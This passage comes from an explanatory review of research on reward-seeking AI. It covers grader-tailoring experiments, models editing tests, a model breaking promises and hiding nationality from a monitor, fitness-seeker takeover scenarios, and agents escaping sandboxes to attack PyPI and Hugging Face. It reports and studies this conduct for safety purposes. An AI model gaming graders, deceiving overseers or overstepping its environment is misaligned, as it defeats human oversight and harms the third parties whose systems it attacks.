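Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive points in its training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable, which included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, and ran them on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of the sets involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but only the style of the code counted.

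Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was set against. Højmark and colleagues put the probability of a real increase at over 99.9% in each case. When neither authority was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but on a set of longer, more realistic exercises the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%.

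Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so a second experiment set the grader's preference against honesty. The model had to finish a programming task using a file-editing tool that it had no permission to use. A supervisor would grant permission only if the model promised never to use the tool, so it could either keep its promise and fail the task or break it and finish. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

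| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. In one transcript from the other condition, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its answers usually get marks for passing tests, made the promise and then broke it by using the tool.

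In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

The later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could widen the gap without any change in motive. Among the longest answers to the ten tasks with a moral conflict, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks met that condition, which weakens this check. They also found that all four checkpoints could state the grader's preferences equally well when asked directly, and that the trend held for answers of similar length. An increase in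 reward-seeking is the most likely explanation, though some of the trend may come from better recall.

### Models that had learned to cheat

If reinforcement learning with a faulty grader causes reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat should seek reward more. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, supplied two such models. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on programming tasks and rewarded them for passing tests by any means. Both learned to edit the test files, which is reward tampering.

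On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These figures are for one choice of style, whether to build a list in a single expression or with a loop, but the gap also rose for the other two styles. The documents didn't mention editing test files or any other cheat, so a habit of editing tests can't explain why the models changed how they built lists. The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders.

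The same kind of training had a large effect on one model and a modest effect on the other, which matters for the question of inevitability. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company. But Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

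### What the measurements leave open

These experiments count against the strongest reading of Turner's objection. Højmark and colleagues invented the grader's preferences and taught them to the models after the reinforcement learning, so the models could not have formed habits about those preferences during that training. They must have used a belief about the grader to choose what to do. But no task let the models get reward without doing the work or take over the scoring, so Turner's prediction about systems that value reward itself is still untested.

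The method also can't distinguish a model that wants only a high score from a schemer that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, because both would produce the same gap. The two could behave very differently once the grader was gone, which affects how dangerous each would be.

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% does not measure the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might teach the model that graders also reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite early evidence for the second possibility, from an experiment in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

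A model may also seek reward in one setting and not in another. Højmark and colleagues chose programming because developers train models on it heavily and its tests make the grader obvious. They limit their claims to the tasks they ran, most of which were short. The agent in the 2022 argument plans far ahead and acts to secure its future reward, but a model that tailors a single answer to its grader may do neither.

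The upward trend comes from one training run of one model, but other models have shown signs of the same thing. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

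The method may stop working as models improve, because a model might realise that somebody had planted a belief in it and hide its response. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model suspecting this, but they had to adjust the documents and the training many times to get reliable results. If a new model showed no gap, they couldn't easily tell whether it didn't seek reward or the documents hadn't worked.

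### Understanding the grader before exploiting it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how a smaller model learned to exploit its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight programming model, on about 3,200 problems. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. One loophole was to submit an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Another was to add a configuration file that changes how the tests run, which is closer to tampering. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the solutions worked.

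At each checkpoint they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how a wrong one might pass. These questions tested three abilities, which they also looked for in the model's internal activity. The abilities appeared in a fixed order, all before the model began cheating regularly.

| What the model could do | Training step, from internal activity | Training step, from its answers |
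|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predict whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explain how a wrong solution gets through | 96 | 103 |
| Cheat in at least a quarter of its solutions | – | 164 |

The model did cheat occasionally before it understood what it was doing. When Beigi and colleagues examined its reasoning about a fixed set of cheating solutions, it defended 82% of them as correct at step 40 and 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. This sequence partly supports both sides of the dispute. As Turner would expect, the first exploits didn't come from a desire to fool the grader, but reinforcement learning then strengthened both the cheating and an accurate understanding of why it worked.

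That understanding predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did. Some checkpoints cheated in fewer than 5% of their solutions but did well on all three questions, and 20 steps later they were cheating in 37%. Others already cheated in 15–30% but did badly on the questions, and they later cheated in only 25%. The model's written reasoning would have been a less reliable guide, because it left out about a third of the exploits that the model could explain when asked.

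A model could use an ability to predict the grader to write correct code that also passes the tests, so the ability is not itself a motive. Beigi and colleagues describe it as useful both for this and for cheating, but they showed that the cheating depended on it. Removing the traces of the three abilities from the model's internal activity cut the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected how well the model programmed without a grader. The removal also made the model fail the flawed tests more often, so they don't recommend it as a remedy.

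They then changed the reward at step 180 of training. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third. When they instead rewarded it for passing the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but it could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps of accurate reward they brought back the flawed tests, and the model was cheating in a quarter of its solutions within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The accurate reward had changed the model's behaviour without removing what it had learned, so its good behaviour under accurate tests gave little indication of how it would behave under flawed ones.

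## How dangerous a system that only wants a high score would be

The o3 measurements suggest that training can make a model care about its grader, but they don't show how much harm such a model would do if it were far more capable. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen concludes that models that want to score well are safer than models with long-term plans. He thinks they could still cause a catastrophe in four ways, only one of which resembles the 2022 argument. Mallen, who also co-wrote the analysis of why training leaves a model's motive open, calls this analysis speculative, but parts of it have been tested against evidence from 2026.

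### What a fitness-seeker wants

Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for a model whose motive is to do well in training and evaluation. In an earlier post, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, he describes three main kinds:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the highest reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, such as all the steps of one programming task.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the reward that will reinforce the action it is taking now.
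- An influence-seeker wants to be the model that does the work after release, and will give up reward to get there.

He expects real models to have blurred versions of these motives and thinks much of the danger comes from models that are partly fitness-seeking but otherwise well-meaning.

### Why it may be safer than a schemer

Developers can supply the high score a reward-seeker wants while giving up almost nothing, but people may be unable to satisfy a schemer's long-term goal without losing control of the world.

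Copies of a schemer share a goal, so each has a reason to cover for the others. Copies of a reward-seeker each want reward for their own episode, so one would report another if doing so earned reward. A single copy working alone would find it hard to take over the world in the few actions an episode allows.

Reward-seekers should also be easier to notice, because they can't put off seeking reward. Mallen proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to withdraw it afterwards. But the model has to believe the offer, and if developers punish models that accept, later models may learn that such offers are traps.

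Influence-seekers have fewer of these advantages. They have a reason to hide anything that might stop their release, and they would be hard to satisfy if they wanted the most important work.

### How much protection a short episode gives

The agent in the 2022 argument values future reward without any time limit, so it keeps finding reasons to make its reward more secure. An agent that seeks reward only within its current episode has no use for protection after the episode ends, such as a system that deflects comets next century.

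In a simple model, a system that cares only about its reward for the current episode can need much better odds to attempt a takeover than a patient agent would. Suppose the episode's reward is between 0 and 1, cooperating earns h on average, and a takeover earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above h. If it expects 0.9 from honest work, that chance must be above 90%. One of the patient agents in Saklakov's model, with a discount factor of 0.999, would try at any chance above 10%.

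On a task that nobody can complete honestly, a model that cares only about its score in the current episode has almost no chance of scoring well by honest means, so it has almost nothing to lose by doing something drastic. The threat of retraining wouldn't deter it, because retraining happens after the episode ends. This short horizon therefore makes reckless actions more attractive to the model, even though it makes a takeover less attractive.

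The danger also depends on what the model treats as one episode. If developers keep training a model while it works, and score each action by its contribution to the whole project, the model may treat its entire deployment as one episode. It would then have time to take over and a reason to coordinate all its actions. Developers could instead divide the work into small tasks with separate rewards, though this would make the work less coordinated. Some researchers also propose building agents with short horizons.

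### Work that only looks good

In Mallen's first route to catastrophe, a fitness-seeker causes harm through bad safety research, without taking over itself. AI companies increasingly use models to develop the next generation, including for safety research. A fitness-seeker does well only at what somebody might check, and safety research is hard to check, so its reports could be convincing but wrong. Mallen compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Developers who relied on such reports might build a more powerful system that they couldn't control.

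Wang and Huang modelled the same neglect of ungraded qualities, but with much lower stakes. It would probably damage safety research more than capabilities work, where researchers can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score rises. Mallen acknowledges that sloppy work might even help if it slowed AI development and people used the time to do the safety research themselves.

This route needs the fewest assumptions of the four. The system needs neither a long horizon nor the ability to defeat humanity, and current models already play down problems in their work. But poor work is weak evidence of a motive, since a model may do badly on hard-to-check tasks because its training gave it little feedback on them.

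### Motives that change after release

A model may also start with modest goals and develop more ambitious ones. Mallen suggests several ways this could begin. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because somebody gave it an ambitious task. It might tell a lie and then need bigger lies to cover it. Or it might realise nobody is issuing reward any more, and start to reflect on what it wants instead.

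If one copy of a model developed a long-term goal, it could spread that goal to other copies through shared memory, messages or code. A long-term goal gives a model a reason to recruit help, while wanting reward on the current task gives it no reason to stop that desire from being changed. Mallen therefore warns against assuming that a model's motives at release will last.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in this way, using 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those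 that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These large effects support Mallen's warning that testing one model alone can miss what a group will do. But the agents spread a shortcut rather than an ambition, and most also copied a cheat labelled as having failed review, which a pure reward-seeker would have no reason to do. Imitation seems to explain at least part of the spread.

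### Manipulation by others

If a small reward is enough to satisfy a model, a hostile government, a criminal or another AI system could easily bribe it to help them against its developers. Mallen thinks selfish copies of a model might come to cooperate in a takeover this way, with a single ambitious copy promising the others whatever they want. They could believe the promise if the takeover looked likely to succeed, since the winner would give up almost nothing by keeping it.

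He also considers a stranger possibility, in which nobody contacts the model. It could foresee that whoever eventually holds power might reward AI systems that had helped, and so help without being offered anything. He calls this plausible but quite uncertain. It depends on the model counting something it receives years later as reward for what it does today, which is far from the usual picture of a reward-seeker.

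### Taking control to secure the reward

The remaining route is closest to the 2022 argument. In the simple model above, developers can raise h to 0.99 by giving the system nearly everything it wants. It would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 99%. A vastly superhuman system might have such a chance. It might also doubt that people would keep rewarding it during an upheaval, which would lower h. Mallen expects that at some level of capability, taking even a small thing by force becomes more reliable than depending on people for it. Selfish copies capable of this could probably also find a way to cooperate.

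Early warnings might not prevent this. Developers racing each other could train a model to stop showing the misbehaviour they had noticed without removing the motive behind it. Like testing before release, this training selects against open reward-seekers and leaves influence-seekers and schemers.

Mallen has some doubt that a system able to take over would still be a fitness-seeker, because competition and reflection both favour more ambitious motives. His conclusion is weaker than the 2022 argument in that a wish for reward gives less capable systems little reason to seize control, but broader in that a system that starts with that wish may not keep it.

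### Cheating rates

Advanced models differ widely in how often they cheat. If fitness-seeking were an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning, they should all cheat when they can. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

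Cheating varies too widely to be a fixed consequence of the method. Developers' choices evidently matter a great deal, even within one company.

The rates are much weaker evidence about motive. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect as cheating. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which could be carelessness. A low rate is ambiguous too, because an honest model and a schemer that recognises the test would both get one. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may well be right, but good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is not equally strong reassurance about those settings.

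In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. On its cybersecurity tasks, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese summary, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute attributed the behaviour largely to how developers train their models, and cautioned that cheating need not involve an intention to deceive. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), so developers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

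### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes this as a prominent case of reward hacking.

That September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents involving its own Claude models. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected.

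In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions.

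Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its assigned environment just as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

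Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence. These findings fit Mallen's picture of a narrow motive and a short horizon, and are evidence against a long-term plan. They also fit a model that has a strong habit of finishing tasks but isn't motivated by its score. There is a hint of something closer to reward-seeking in the training data for Mythos 5. In about 2–3% of training episodes, the model reasoned its way around a rule, and in 42% of those its justification was that the tests wouldn't check.

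Impossible tasks contributed to the attacks, as the simple model predicts. Two of the four models had lost access to their intended target before they attacked anyone else. One of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the other incident and told the model that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, the model stopped every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A harmless way to end the task was enough to make it stop, at least at that point, although it may simply have been following the new instruction.

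The incidents also qualify Mallen's claim that fitness-seekers are noticeable, because the models left evidence but someone still had to look for it. Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 Opus 4.6 incident until August, and its testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and no agent in any of its cases effectively erased the evidence from its logs.

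Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran nine models in it. Eight were ordinary models, and they never carried out the attack. The ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking, carried it out in 38% of runs. The results show that learning to cheat in training can lead to much more serious behaviour, but that ordinary training doesn't always have this result.

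### The review of evidence for loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the experimental evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. They assessed whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory.

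They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. Reward hacking got the same rating, based on two studies in which models progressed from simple cheating to directly tampering with their reward. Tampering was rare, however, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. Evidence on whether models could copy themselves to other computers was mixed. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

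The review rightly corrects anyone who treats a striking laboratory result as proof that a system wants to take over. But it gives little reassurance about the present, because it covers systems available up to mid-2025, before the break-ins. The reviewers also say that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. They left out cases in which people lose control by handing decisions to systems they no longer understand. Mallen's first route, through convincing but worthless safety research, is largely a case of this.

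### Better rewards and satisfied wants

Mallen's most direct remedy for poor work is to improve the reward, especially late in training and on safety research. A fitness-seeker should adapt quickly, since it only has to learn what now scores well. If developers had always described their rewards honestly, telling it about the change might be enough. Improving the reward leaves the model's motive in place, much as Beigi and colleagues' model still knew the loopholes after they corrected its reward.

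Anthropic has evidence that better training tasks help. It made some tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It also took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained a copy on more tasks designed to teach good behaviour. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that copy averaged 2.8, while the released model, which started from the same half-trained version, averaged 4.1. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave its early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training. It did so partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and partly because employees found the version trained without them more usable.

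Developers can also try to stop cheating from shaping a model's character by telling the model during training that it may exploit the grader, a method called "inoculation prompting". A model that cheats is then following instructions, so cheating need not teach it to defy them. Mallen considers this promising, but worries that it could show a model how to behave one way in training while protecting different values, as a schemer does.

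If a model still wants reward, developers could give it a high score in advance and keep it there while the model appears to cooperate, leaving it free to concentrate on being useful. Mallen and a colleague propose deliberately giving models a mild form of reward-seeking that developers can switch off in this way. However, a satisfied model may work less hard, and drawing attention to reward could make cheating more common. The arrangement also fails against a system confident enough to take control. Monitoring offers further protection, but it too becomes less reliable as models grow more capable.

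### Training on reasons

Another approach is to give a model better motives from the start. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed or framed people in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

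The researchers then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This cut the rate to about 1% with a twenty-eighth of the text the earlier method needed to reach that level. The quality of the reasoning mattered most. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment than models trained on imitations of the test, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the test.

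This is good evidence that training can shape how a model behaves in situations it hasn't met, but not that it can cure fitness-seeking. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encouraged it. Their tests also measured whether a model would do wrong to achieve an assigned goal or to survive, not whether it would give up a high score to do honest work.

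Later results from Anthropic point to the same limits. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., July 2026) described four further kinds of failure in advanced models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In its September assessment, Anthropic called training extremely powerful future models to be robustly aligned "an unsolved technical challenge". Training on reasons seems to generalise better than training on examples alone, but nobody has shown that it would still work in a system powerful enough to take what it wants.

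## Agents limited in how far ahead or how hard they optimise

Some designs leave an agent seeking reward but limit what it will do to get it, either by shortening its horizon or by stopping it from always choosing the highest-scoring plan. Training on reasons, by contrast, tries to change a model's goals. The 2022 argument needs all six of its assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a design that makes any one of them false. Cohen and colleagues discussed four approaches of this kind: myopia (pursuing only near-term reward), imitation, quantilisation and risk aversion.

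Cohen doubts that developers would avoid the argument's assumptions by accident. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he used deliberately optimistic figures and gave a 10% chance that, if developers did not try to avoid the assumptions, at least one would fail for every dangerously advanced agent they built. But he exempted proposals for myopic agents, and for agents kept close to an imitation of human behaviour, from his general criticism of safety research. His later work has weakened the case for the second exemption.

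### An agent sealed in a room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed an agent called boxed myopic AI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads what it prints on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. If the operator presses a button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0.

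The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward, even if the agent knew how to get it. The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The locked door is meant to address this assumption by providing such an argument.

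The agent has to learn its world model, which leaves a gap. It might suspect that its true reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and persuade the operator to start an outside process that later alters the memory. This is the camera hypothesis again, and the agent's experience can't refute it if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent a strong bias against such hypotheses, which is meant to make the third assumption false. The more memory cells a world model needs to predict what happens during an episode, the less weight it starts with. A model that tracks only the room should need fewer cells than one that also tracks events outside, so it should start with more weight.

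They prove that the agent will probably become unambitious in the long run, meaning that from some episode onwards it always plans with a world model in which it can't raise its reward by influencing the outside world. The probability of this approaches 1 as the memory penalty gets more severe. The proof assumes that the real world is among the models the agent considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any very accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The evidence for the last assumption is modest. On a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning programs, those that performed above the median used more memory in larger environments.

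The theorem doesn't show when the safe period begins. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

The agent is also guaranteed to eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor sometimes chooses the agent's actions while it learns, but steps in less and less often. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to do far better than the mentor. But no computer could run the algorithm, because it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Any practical version would be an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

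Even a perfect version could only give advice, and only on tasks that somebody can judge within an episode. It would earn reward for being convincing, whether or not it was right. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators who discover a faulty proposal could use a later episode to ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high reward. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

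The theorem covers only whether the agent is motivated to influence the outside world, but the operator eventually leaves with its advice. Even an agent without that motive could produce a persuasive but faulty reactor design that kills people.

A developer would be tempted to give the agent outside access, because an agent that can test its code online, order supplies and answer customers is worth much more than one that prints text for a single person in a locked room. Isolation can also fail by mistake, as it did when Claude models broke into outside systems during tests.

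### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A training method from Google DeepMind keeps the short horizon but doesn't need the room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, named it after its two parts, myopic optimisation and non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if the rewards that follow it are high, even if they arrive many steps later. MONA strengthens an action only according to its own score:

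score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

MONA targets the fourth assumption, that the agent can test the camera hypothesis while losing little reward. An agent with a one-step horizon has no later steps in which to use the result, so it has no reason to give up any reward for a test.

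Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result about incentives. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would bring more of what the agent maximises. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only for the state and score that follow from its current action. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick that would earn it reward later, but it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

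They compared the two methods in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. The third was a simple grid world without a language model.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Trivial tests, and code that passed them but did badly on better ones | Lower measured reward, but better code |
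| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without knowing nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the programming task, another copy of the language model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the code then scores 1 against the trivial tests and 0.7 against the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.6. Under MONA, the reward for writing either kind of test is 0.9, so training doesn't push the model towards trivial ones. This works even if the overseer never notices that trivial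 tests are a problem.

The loan task tested for hidden messages. In the simulated data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summary. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it described a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English applicant with the same figures, it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's were unaffected.

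The grid world illustrates the 2022 argument on a small scale. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling into the hole, so an agent that covered the camera with one box could score twice. Agents with longer horizons found this trick more often, although they also tended to do the task better. When the researchers made the overseer's judgement less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, so developers with a poor overseer have a practical reason to lengthen the horizon.

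These results are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive that ordinary training creates, at least in tasks designed to include one, but they don't show that it would contain a superhuman agent. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. Developers would have to make each step small enough that the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how severe this constraint would be for a strongly superhuman system. MONA also controls only what training rewards, so a model that had acquired a long-term goal some other way could still plan to achieve it.

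If the overseer's approval were perfect, an agent trained with MONA would learn the best possible policy. With real overseers, it misses good strategies that they can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. An overseer would have given it low approval, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it.

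A developer has several reasons to abandon or weaken MONA. Ordinary training reaches a higher measured reward almost by definition, so MONA looks worse to anyone who judges by that number, even where it produces better work. Basing approval on real results instead of predictions is also tempting. When the researchers tried something close to this, by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the summary by the result, the hidden messages came back.

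In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the dangers were still limited and developers could watch for reward hacking instead. That was before models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, so the advice should be reconsidered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, presents short-sighted training as a way to avoid long-term optimisation without reducing performance over shorter periods.

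### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a different limit in 2015. Her agent, the quantiliser, may look far ahead but doesn't pick the plan it ranks highest. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser confined to things the person might do.

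This makes the second assumption false. A quantiliser may understand that testing the camera hypothesis would be worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably act on that understanding. If people in its position almost never hold paper in front of the camera, it will rarely do so either.

Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can cause. Let D(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour includes action a. The quantiliser draws from a fraction q of that behaviour, so it takes any action with a probability of at most D(a)/q. If an action's harm h(a) is never negative, then

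expected harm ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × h(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times its usual level. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions rank in the top 1%, as they would if seizing the reward were the best way to get it. The table shows this worst case for one decision and for 1,000 independent ones.

| Chance of catastrophe in ordinary behaviour, per decision | Highest chance with q = 0.01 | Highest chance over 1,000 decisions |
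|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | Certain | Certain |

The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being extremely safe, and it weakens the more often anyone uses the agent. It weakens much faster if a catastrophe takes several steps and the agent quantilises each one separately. Suppose a takeover needs three unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each with 1% probability. A person would complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If each step ranks in the top 1% when its turn comes, the quantiliser completes the sequence every time. If it instead chose among whole plans, its chance of completing the sequence would be at most 1 in 10,000, but it would have to commit to a long plan in advance. According to MIRI, Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilisers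 do badly in repeated games.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilisers among the decision rules in their analysis of power-seeking, so optimising less hard isn't enough by itself. The protection comes from a base distribution in which seizing power is rare.

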